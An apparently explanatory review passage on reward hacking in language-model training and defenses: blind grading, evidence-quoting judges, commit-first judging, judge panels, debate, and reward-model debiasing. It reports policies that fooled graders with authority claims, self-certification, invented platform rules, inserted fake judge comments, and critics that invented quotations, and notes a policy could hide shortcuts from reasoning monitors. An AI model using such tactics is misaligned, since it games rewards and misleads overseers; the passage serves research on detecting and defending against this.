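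During training, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* both hide the policy's private reasoning from the judge and show only its final answer. The judge therefore can't reward claims of authority in the reasoning, but it still sees those in the final answer.

In a direct test, researchers would train separate copies of one policy on scores for original, filtered and rewritten answers. They would have to count authority claims in each policy's unedited answers, since filtering would hide these claims whatever the policy had learned. They would also need to check accuracy and the use of hedges, because a rewriter could make either worse without lowering the reward.

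### The comparison with blind review

Academic journals hide authors' names for much the same reason. Popov cites an experiment in which referees thought the same paper was more novel, relevant and clear when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) that people trusted accurate AI answers more when the researchers attributed them to a doctor. Medical experts rated AI answers higher when they didn't know the source.

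Blind review corresponds to dropping the metadata and removing remarks that identify the writer. References and hedges stay in because referees need them to judge the argument, and nobody rewrites the paper before the referees read it. Blind review also protects only partially, since a referee may recognize an author's style or find a draft of the paper online.

Journals have one advantage over developers, because an author submits only a few papers a year and seldom learns which sentence impressed a referee. A policy receives scores for many thousands of answers, so if the filter misses a wording that raises the score, the policy can learn to use it routinely within a single training run.

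## Making the grader check the answer itself

Having the grader check the answer itself is a more direct defense than filtering what it reads, because a grader that checks an answer has less need to rely on the policy's claims about it. Researchers have tried methods ranging from a one-sentence warning to making the grader solve the whole problem, and those that require more independent work from the grader have generally worked better.

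### Warnings in the judge's instructions

Hwang and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. On the MATH benchmark, the instruction weakened the effect of appeals to consistency and pity, but not of appeals to reciprocity or to the judge's identity. Claims of expert approval had raised this judge's MATH scores by only 1.7% without the instruction, so the test couldn't show much about whether the instruction works against them.

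In a second test, the judge had to explain its reasoning before giving a score. This tended to make persuasion more effective, because the judge often worked the persuasive sentences into its explanation. A judge can evidently write a long explanation without checking the answer.

More specific warnings can do better. In the test with invented citations, telling judges that references don't make an answer correct removed roughly half of their errors. But the wrong answers in that test didn't change, whereas a policy in training can keep searching for something the warning doesn't stop. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with the policy that invented platform rules. Rewording the judge's instructions hadn't stopped it, so they also added rules to the system message, which gpt-oss-120b's developers had trained it to rank above other text. The judge still failed to detect the trick.

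### Quoting the evidence

Wang and colleagues went further and made the judge show what it was giving credit for. Their most detailed version, for GPT-4o mini, works as follows:

1. The judge receives the rubric and the answer with its lines numbered, and treats everything in the answer as material to assess, never as an instruction.
2. For each criterion, it gives two verdicts. One is what an ordinary grader would decide, and the other is whether the answer really meets the criterion once the judge disregards any shortcuts.
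3. It copies one or two exact quotations that support the verdict and gives their line numbers.
4. A script checks that each quotation appears word for word in the line cited.

The instructions list five shortcuts: "unsupported self-certification", addressing the grader, listing what an answer should contain without supplying it, repeating the rubric's keywords, and padding. If an answer contains unsupported self-certification, the judge must still give credit for real content elsewhere in it.

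Qwen3-32B was the judge in a similar regrading of the policy that had learned to vouch for its own answers. This time the script removed credit if a quotation was missing, or was only a heading or an instruction to the reader to provide something.

| Stage | Average score of 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.8297 |
| New instructions, before the script's checks | 0.4224 |
| After the script's checks | 0.4040 |

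The new instructions account for about 96% of the drop. The quotations may still have mattered, because the instructions also required the judge to find them, and looking for them may have made it stricter. Another regrading, with the same warning but no request for quotations, would separate the two effects.

A quotation shows that an answer contains a statement, but the statement may still be false. An answer claiming that 1,001 is prime could include the sentence "No number between 2 and 31 divides 1,001", which is false but easy to quote. GPT-4o mini is instructed not to treat ordinary mistakes or invented facts as shortcuts, and it doesn't have to provide a quotation for properties of the whole answer, such as its organization.

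Wang and colleagues used the procedure only to grade finished policies. If it supplied the reward, a policy could learn to write one short, quotable and possibly false sentence for each criterion. To catch the false ones, the grader needs evidence from outside the answer, which it can get by opening the cited sources or working on the problem itself.

### Solving the problem before looking

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows that telling a judge to work on the problem is not enough. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B was both the policy and the judge. It wrote four answers to each of 128 school arithmetic questions from GSM8K, then judged them without seeing the correct results. Zhou used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected, then repeated the process. Zhou calls this self-play. Zhou measured real accuracy by comparing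 the model's answers to 1,319 other questions with the known results, which were not used in training.

Self-play raised the judge's acceptance rate from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of answers that were right stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct results instead of the judge's approval, the acceptance rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by three percentage points, so rewarding the judge's approval caused the rise in acceptance without a matching rise in accuracy.

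After self-play, the policy fooled the judge without boasting, using neatly laid-out answers that contained arithmetic mistakes. These answers were shorter on average than the wrong answers that had fooled the judge before. The experiment therefore tests whether a judge can find errors, not whether it can resist claims of authority.

Zhou then tried two ways of making the judge do the arithmetic, using a sample of 128 questions. In the first, Zhou instructed the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if it was unsure. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. In the second, the judge could still see the policy's answer but had to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing the two. The policy's answer passed only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%.

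The judge solved 93% of these problems correctly when it didn't see the policy's answer. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate, here about 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, which means the judge was either following the policy's answer or not solving the problems itself.

The size of the benefit follows from a short calculation. Let a be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is the share of answers that are right and accepted plus the share that are wrong and accepted:

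pass rate = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR

Subtracting the accuracy a gives the gap between the judge's approval and the truth:

gap = (1 − a)FPR − a·FNR

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers and 800 are wrong. The table assumes that both versions of the judge accept 97% of the right answers, the rate Zhou measured when the judge solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers.

| | Told to recompute | Made to commit first |
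|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 200 | 194 | 194 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 800 | 575 | 10 |
| Pass rate | 76.9% | 20.4% |
| Gap | 56.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Accepted answers that are right | 25% | 95% |

The formula also shows that a policy has more to gain from fooling the judge when it is less accurate. The gap can't exceed 1 − a, so a policy that is right 95% of the time can inflate its pass rate by at most five points. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning and requiring a short, structured answer. When the model could reason at length, it started at 76 to 88% accuracy, and the gap after self-play was 9 to 13 points. The 74-point gap in the main experiment is therefore not typical of this model on school arithmetic, but similar gaps could appear when a stronger model works on problems near the limit of its abilities.

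The order of the judge's work may not explain the whole improvement. When the experiment was repeated with a Gemma policy, the ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first had up to 2,048. The commit-first rule also replaces the judge's final opinion with a comparison, so an answer passes only if its result matches the judge's. A test in which the judge had the longer limit but still gave its own opinion would show how much each change contributes.

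Hiding the policy's answer until the judge has finished its own is probably safer than asking the judge to commit to an answer first while the policy's is visible. In tests by Mammen and colleagues, endorsements swayed the models answering the questions, so a judge that can see "a board-certified physician approved this" might commit to the same wrong answer. Zhou's results were about equally good whether or not the answer was visible, but the answers in that experiment contained no such claims.

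Zhou also trained policies using the judge's independent solution as the reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the policies were no longer rewarded for convincing mistakes, but their arithmetic accuracy stayed roughly flat.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

The method depends on a capable judge. Zhou tested it on programming problems by generating 16 programs for each and letting a judge choose among them. The judge accepted a larger share of the chosen programs than passed hidden tests. When the judge committed to a solution first, this gap fell from 37.8 to 22.7 points for Qwen3-8B, but it grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

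The judge also needs an answer it can compare exactly, such as a number. A request for medical advice or an essay has many acceptable answers, and a judge that rejected all but its own would be useless. Zhou suggests a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

### Why a panel of judges failed

Judges from different companies can accept the same wrong answers. Zhou used a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B that accepted an answer only if all three approved it. After a model was trained by self-play against Qwen3-4B alone, the panel accepted 55% of its wrong answers in the run that Zhou describes in most detail, and 65% on average over three runs.

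In the detailed run, the three judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Overlapping mistakes therefore explain only about eight points of the panel's 55% acceptance rate. The larger problem is that each judge accepted most of the wrong answers on its own.

The policy had trained against only one of the three judges, but its mistakes became more convincing to the other two as well. After self-play, all three judges accepted wrong answers to 255 questions on which they had not all accepted the policy's earlier answer. On 117 of those questions, none of them had accepted it. Zhou attributes this to all the judges responding to how plausible a solution looks. If looking more plausible makes every judge more likely to approve a solution, it also makes the solution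 more likely to pass a majority or unanimous vote.

Training directly against the panel did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

### Stronger graders

A stronger grader makes fewer mistakes, but a policy can still learn to exploit the ones that remain. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and let them write out their working. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and answered only yes or no when asked whether the final answer was correct.

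Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings of policy and judge). Qwen2.5-7B did best, accepting 16 to 22% of wrong answers at the start and 47 to 54% late in training, while the other judges ended at 76 to 99%. A judge's size did not reliably predict its quality. With the smaller policy, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 76% of wrong answers late in training and OLMo 2 7B accepted 89%, compared with 47% for Qwen2.5-7B.

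Qwen2.5-7B accepted one answer in which the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31. A judge that added the three numbers would have got 41.

No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one made no clear gain. The judge may therefore not have caused the smaller policy's lack of progress. Better judges usually had a larger lead over the policy, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a judge's quality from the effect of its lead.

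*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a more encouraging result for stronger judges. Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B to grade its answers against a rubric. Every 25 steps, they checked the rubric criteria for which an answer had just gained credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it. Requiring all three to agree probably misses some errors.

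| Judge during training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited about 10% of criteria in medicine and 20% in science, compared with about 5% for GPT-OSS-120B in both. Over the training runs, GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. Training therefore turned a modest difference between the graders into a large one, just as it can amplify the effect of a small bonus for a claim.

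Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, are consistent with this. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. The researchers ran each setup only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In about a third of these mistakes, they gave credit for something the answer only implied, which is the weakness that self-certification exploits. In the rest, they accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion or that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

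More reasoning by a judge doesn't necessarily stop a policy from fooling it either. Liu and colleagues trained judges that reasoned for about 43, 200 or 982 tokens on average. Judges that reasoned longer gave scores closer to gpt-oss-120b's, and gpt-oss-120b gave higher scores to the policies trained with them. But the policy that invented platform rules was also trained with a judge that reasoned at length, and it fooled gpt-oss-120b too.

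### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it is given. In the Scale AI experiments in medicine, the three strongest models chose the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B over its starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on checking facts or avoiding faults.

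*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of this problem to adding up the scores for each criterion, because an answer can miss the most important criterion and make up the points by meeting several easy ones. The researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

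The researchers then grouped the criteria, gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them, and added conditions that would cancel the credit, such as delaying urgent care. On criteria that doctors had written and that training hadn't used, the trained model scored 36.8, compared with 26.0 when it was trained on the ordinary sum. The model had scored 54.1 before this training, so the change recovered less than half of the points lost with the ordinary sum.

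These faults matter for authority claims because many such claims are easy to add to an answer. If a rubric gives points for mentioning a clinical guideline, a policy can earn them by naming a real guideline that doesn't apply to the patient. A stronger judge would confirm that the guideline exists, but the answer could still be bad advice.

### Paying a second model to find mistakes

In debate, a second model argues against the answer before the judge decides, which gives a weak judge checks it might not be able to make alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests this on competition-style mathematics. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both a solver, which writes a solution, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.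 If six of the eight votes favor the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

Without a critic, the policy learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In a run with a weaker judge, the policy invented the judge's endorsement by inserting the comment "The judge is convinced".

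With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic, but declined without one. That stability may matter more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

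Part of the stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A run with the same slower training but no critic would show how much the critic contributed.

In another experiment, the judge saw two solutions and had to choose the better one. The policy learned to fool the judge faster in this setup, because the judge's choices depended partly on things other than correctness.

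The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only by winning votes against the solver, and late in training it rarely called a solution correct.

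The critic became less honest when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. A script like the one Wang and colleagues used would catch the invented quotations but not the false claims. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's accuracy, although both sides also resorted to bold type and capital letters.

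A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which the DeepMind paper discusses, went less well. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse during training. The DeepMind researchers think this may be because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their starting model could already mostly solve and judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer can test this in advance on problems with known answers. This is harder for medical or legal advice, where there may be no agreed answer and the critic could make authority claims of its own.

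## Training the preference out of the reward model

Filtering or checking answers leaves the grader's preference for authority claims in place. Developers can also try to remove the preference itself, so that unsupported claims of authority no longer raise the reward model's score and the rest of its scoring stays the same. Researchers have tried retraining the reward model on specially built pairs of answers, correcting its scores during training, and editing its internal computations. Most of their tests cover preferences for length and formatting, and few measure what else changes in a policy trained on the corrected reward.

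### Training on pairs that isolate the claim

In ordinary preference data, an answer that makes a claim usually differs in many other ways from the answer it is compared with. A developer can avoid this by pairing two copies of one answer and adding the claim to only one of them. Because the copies differ only in the claim, the difference between their scores is b. Training the reward model to give each copy an equal chance of being preferred pushes b to zero.

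*RewardExplainer* describes a looser version, which works as follows:

1. Take a pair of answers from human preference data.
2. Leave the preferred answer alone, and have GPT-4o add one superficial feature to the rejected answer with as few other changes as possible.
3. Keep the pair only if the feature is present and the preferred answer is still better.
4. Fine-tune the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score.

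The added features include prestigious language, assertive wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. One example of assertive wording changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy."

These pairs teach the reward model that a superficial feature doesn't make up for a worse answer, but they don't force b to zero. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.0 and the rejected one scores 0.8, but assertive wording raises the rejected answer's score to 1.3. Training can restore the right order by cutting the bonus below 0.2, or by widening the gap for quality and leaving the bonus as it is. The rewriter also adds features only to rejected answers, so the reward model could learn to penalize them everywhere. Penalizing a phrase such as "with roughly 80–90% confidence" would be harmful, because it's useful when it's honest.

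The fine-tuning raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of superficially attractive bad answers, from 69.0% to 74.5%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it only to 70.1%, so the special pairs helped more than extra ordinary data did. On RewardHackBench, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but ordinary data alone reached 76.2%. For a newer reward model from the Skywork series, the special pairs improved accuracy by less than a point over ordinary data on each benchmark.

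### Adjusting the reward by stated confidence

After finding a preference for high confidence scores in reward models, Leng and colleagues proposed two early remedies. Both work with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO.

The first method, PPO-M, fine-tunes an existing reward model on copies of answers that differ only in their stated confidence score. The researchers made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of both the preferred and the rejected answer in each preference pair. They then trained the reward model to favor the high score on the preferred answer and the low score on the rejected one. The goal is to keep the bonus for high confidence but make it depend on the answer's quality.

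The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its output. A program removes the confidence score from the policy's answer, and the reward model scores what remains. The reward is then

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5)

where r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If m is 1.0, the formula gives these rewards:

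| Score without the confidence statement | Reward at confidence 0.9 | Reward at confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.72 | 1.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.92 |

High confidence now raises the reward only when the answer scores above average. But the adjustment is linear in s, so the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating full confidence when its expected score is above average and no confidence when it is below. The formula gives it no incentive to state 0.7 when it is 70% sure. The formula also uses the reward model's score as a proxy for correctness, so a wrong answer that is persuasive enough to score well still earns a bonus for confidence.

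In policy training, both methods generally made confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones across six sets of questions and two starting models. Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-M lowered a Llama 3 8B policy's calibration error on school arithmetic by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident answers sound and how often they are right. These tests covered only numerical scores given on request, so they don't show whether a policy would also stop writing "there is no doubt" in an ordinary answer.

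### Suppressing the features inside the model

A reward model converts an answer into long lists of numbers called activations, and its last layer, the reward head, combines the final list into a score. If some activations track formatting or confidence, a developer may be able to suppress them without retraining the model. A single activation usually reflects several things at once, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to separate them. This second network converts the activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and can convert the features back into activations.

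Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, applied this to Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists:

1. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one in plain text.
2. They ran each pair through the reward model and used an existing sparse autoencoder to extract the features.
3. They picked the ten features that rose most strongly and consistently when Markdown was present.
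4. Whenever the reward model scored an answer, they set those ten features to zero and converted the rest back into activations.

Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models on comparisons where the wrong answer had the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points where the right answer had the better formatting, because the models could no longer use formatting as a shortcut, and by only one point where both answers had the same formatting. Subtracting the average difference in activations without the autoencoder left accuracy close to chance.

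The method may be harder to apply to authority claims, because whether a sentence claims unearned expertise depends on its meaning, which later layers may represent. Most of the Markdown features were in the first few layers, which respond to surface symbols. The autoencoder, built for the base model, reproduced a reward model's activations well only in the first ten layers. The researchers tested one other bias, politeness. Adding polite phrases to rejected answers cut one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the same procedure raised it to 66.0%.

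Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, covered more biases by editing only the reward head. Their method learns to detect seven attributes, among them length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, from text measurements and, for most of them, controlled rewrites. For each attribute it finds C, the direction in which the activations change as the attribute increases. It then edits the head's weights w:

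w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

With λ = 1, the edited score is uncorrelated with the detected attribute on the data used to find C. The method uses the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than two points. For a new set of answers, it selects up to four edits based on which attributes seem to influence the scores most.

The edit can also remove weight from quality, as a made-up example with two activations shows. Suppose the first tracks quality, the second tracks confidence, and the weights are (1.0, 0.5). If confident answers in the data also tend to be good, C might be (0.6, 0.8). The full edit then changes the weights to (0.4, −0.3), removing more than half of the weight on quality and penalizing confidence. The limit on lost accuracy guards against this only on the held-out data.

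Accuracy on JudgeBiasBench rose by an average of 6.9 points across five reward models, about twice the gain from fine-tuning the same models on pairs with altered attributes. The benchmark tests authority and assertiveness separately, but the 6.9-point average also includes its five other test sets, such as those for length and sentiment.

The researchers also used GRPO to train two policies, each once with the original RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model and once with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies trained with the edited version as less verbose and less sycophantic. Quality was higher for one policy (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and about the same for the other. The main comparison doesn't include stated confidence or factual accuracy.

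In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edited individual neurons instead of using an autoencoder. They found neurons whose activations rose or fell with five surface features, such as length, bold type and exclamation marks, and fixed each one at its median value. These neurons made up under 2% of the total. The edited reward models chose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, and policies learned from these pairs through DPO. With a small reward model, the edit raised a Llama 3 policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 47.5% to 50.1%, although its answers stayed about as long as before. A Gemma policy's win rate fell slightly, from 57.2% to 56.6%.

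| Remedy | Tested on confidence or authority? | Tested in policy training? |
|---|---|---|
| RewardExplainer's altered pairs | Yes, including assertive and prestigious wording | No results reported |
| PPO-M and PPO-C | Numerical confidence only | Yes |
| SteerRM | No, formatting and politeness | No results reported |
| BiasReducer | Yes, averaged with other biases | Yes, for quality, verbosity and sycophancy |
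| Shinoda and colleagues' neuron edits | No, length and other surface features | Yes, through DPO |

### How a correction can pass its test and fail in training

Lamparth and colleagues explain why tests of the reward model alone can be misleading. They study a correction that estimates how much a feature contributes to the score and subtracts that amount:

corrected score = r(x, y) − g · φ(x, y)

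Here φ(x, y) is the amount of a feature, such as length, in the answer, and g is the estimated effect of one unit of that feature on the score. To find g, a developer fits the scores of a fixed set of answers as a weighted sum of length, confidence and any other features of interest. If the feature is length, g is the weight on length.

If the developer repeats the fit on the same answers with the corrected scores, the correction guarantees that the weight on length is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. But a policy in training writes new answers, in which length may correlate with different features than it did in the test set.

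Their proof uses a simple grader whose score is length plus confidence plus quality, where quality is what the developer wants. The three are unrelated in the test set, and the correction removes length from the score. Under the formula for ideal training, the correction's effect on the policy depends on how the three are related in the starting model's answers. If longer answers tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and quality, the correction raises average quality by 0.5/β. If the correlation is 0.5, it lowers average quality by the same amount. Removing the reward for length also makes the policy more confident if longer answers tend to be less confident.

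The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every case, so any score computed on the test set is the same too, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Adding answers or features to the fixed test doesn't help, because the missing information is about what the policy writes.

A toy example shows how the wrong answer can get the highest score. A policy can write three answers to a question, and a developer subtracts 0.4 points per 100 tokens to discourage long answers.

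| Answer | Length | Original score | Penalty | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hedged and right | 100 tokens | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Long and right | 400 tokens | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Short, confident and wrong | 100 tokens | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The corrected reward model no longer favors the longer of the two right answers, so a test that compared only those two would suggest the correction had worked. But training on the corrected scores favors the confident wrong answer. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, ideal training makes the policy write the long right answer 98% of the time with the original scores, and the wrong answer more than 99% of the time with the corrected ones.

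The length penalty removed the lead of the answer that had outscored both the confident mistake and the hedged right answer, as any penalty above about 0.13 points per 100 tokens would have. That left the confident mistake with the highest score. The preference for it over the hedged right answer was already there before the penalty, and the gap stayed at 0.6 points afterward. This is bias substitution, in which penalizing one flaw in the grader shifts optimization onto another.

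Lamparth and colleagues found a similar gap between test and use in a published correction that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled, the correction cut the correlation between length and score, averaged over five reward models, from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four recent reward models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length preference. Best-of-n selection and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt, so this preference would guide them. With one reward model, the correction lowered best-of-n accuracy on school arithmetic by 3.6 points.

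### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

To see whether substitution happens in real training, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, this reward model's preference for stated confidence tracked correctness best, though only weakly. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting for 600 steps. The penalty has the same form as the correction above, but they chose its size instead of estimating it.

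| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The strongest penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policies became more confident and much less accurate on the open-ended questions. Their stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty produced no noticeable change in any of these measures, so the penalty was responsible. Checking only length and multiple-choice accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

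The size of the harm is uncertain because each setting had only four policies. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and the shifts at the weaker penalty could be due to chance. Overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence.

The researchers interpret the result as a shift from length to confidence, which fits other evidence that reward models penalize hedging. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. They could repeat it with a reward model that has no preference for confidence. If accuracy still fell, something else would have to be causing the drop, such as what the policy loses when it learns to write less.

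Other flaws could also have taken over. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit which found that the same reward model rewarded invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. A stronger model judge rated both unfavorably. A length penalty could also have increased sycophancy, because among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average. But the trained policies showed no clear change in how often they gave in to users.

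A penalty can also hide a behavior instead of reducing it. Suppose developers penalize a policy whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The policy could learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while taking just as many. The penalty would then look effective to developers who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning.

### Thirty published remedies

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on removing biases from reward models or from preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that its method had removed a bias without shifting the training pressure elsewhere.

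Answer quality fell in at least one setting for five of the 30 methods, though for two of these the evidence comes from the researchers' own retests. For another 12, the papers gave evidence that a policy's answers had improved but didn't measure whether other biases had grown. The remaining 13 papers didn't measure the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 papers measured a policy's stated confidence, although length was the most common target and shorter answers leave less room for hedges.

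The methods may still have worked. An improvement in quality is worth having even if some other bias grows a little, and Lamparth and colleagues count that outcome as a contaminated success. But the papers lack the evidence to distinguish it from an improvement in which no other bias grows.

### What a sound test has to measure

A sound test trains two policies from the same model with the same settings, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, and compares them. Best-of-n selection is a substitute that takes less compute. Researchers then have to measure how often the targeted claim appears in the new answers, how often the answers are right, and how much other biases have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The measure of correctness must not depend on the reward model or on a judge that follows the same instructions,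 since such a judge could share the reward model's mistakes.

A correction that halves every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but it weakens training as much as doubling β would. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.5 raised a claim from 1% of answers to 60%. Halving the scores would bring the final share down to 11%, although the reward model would still rank answers with the claim just as high. The drop would come only from weaker training, which would also reduce everything useful that the policy learns.

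The same correction can help one starting model and harm another, so the test should include at least two models from different families. If quality falls, repeating the test with a weaker correction can show why. If half the correction helps where the full one hurts, the developer subtracted too much, but if every strength hurts, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

The list of other biases should include all six kinds of authority claim, because a policy that stops stating credentials could start inventing endorsements or citations. Researchers would need to check a sample of the sources and count authority claims separately in right and wrong answers. They should also count honest hedges and real, relevant citations, which a successful correction would leave in place. A good result would still apply only to the biases on the list.
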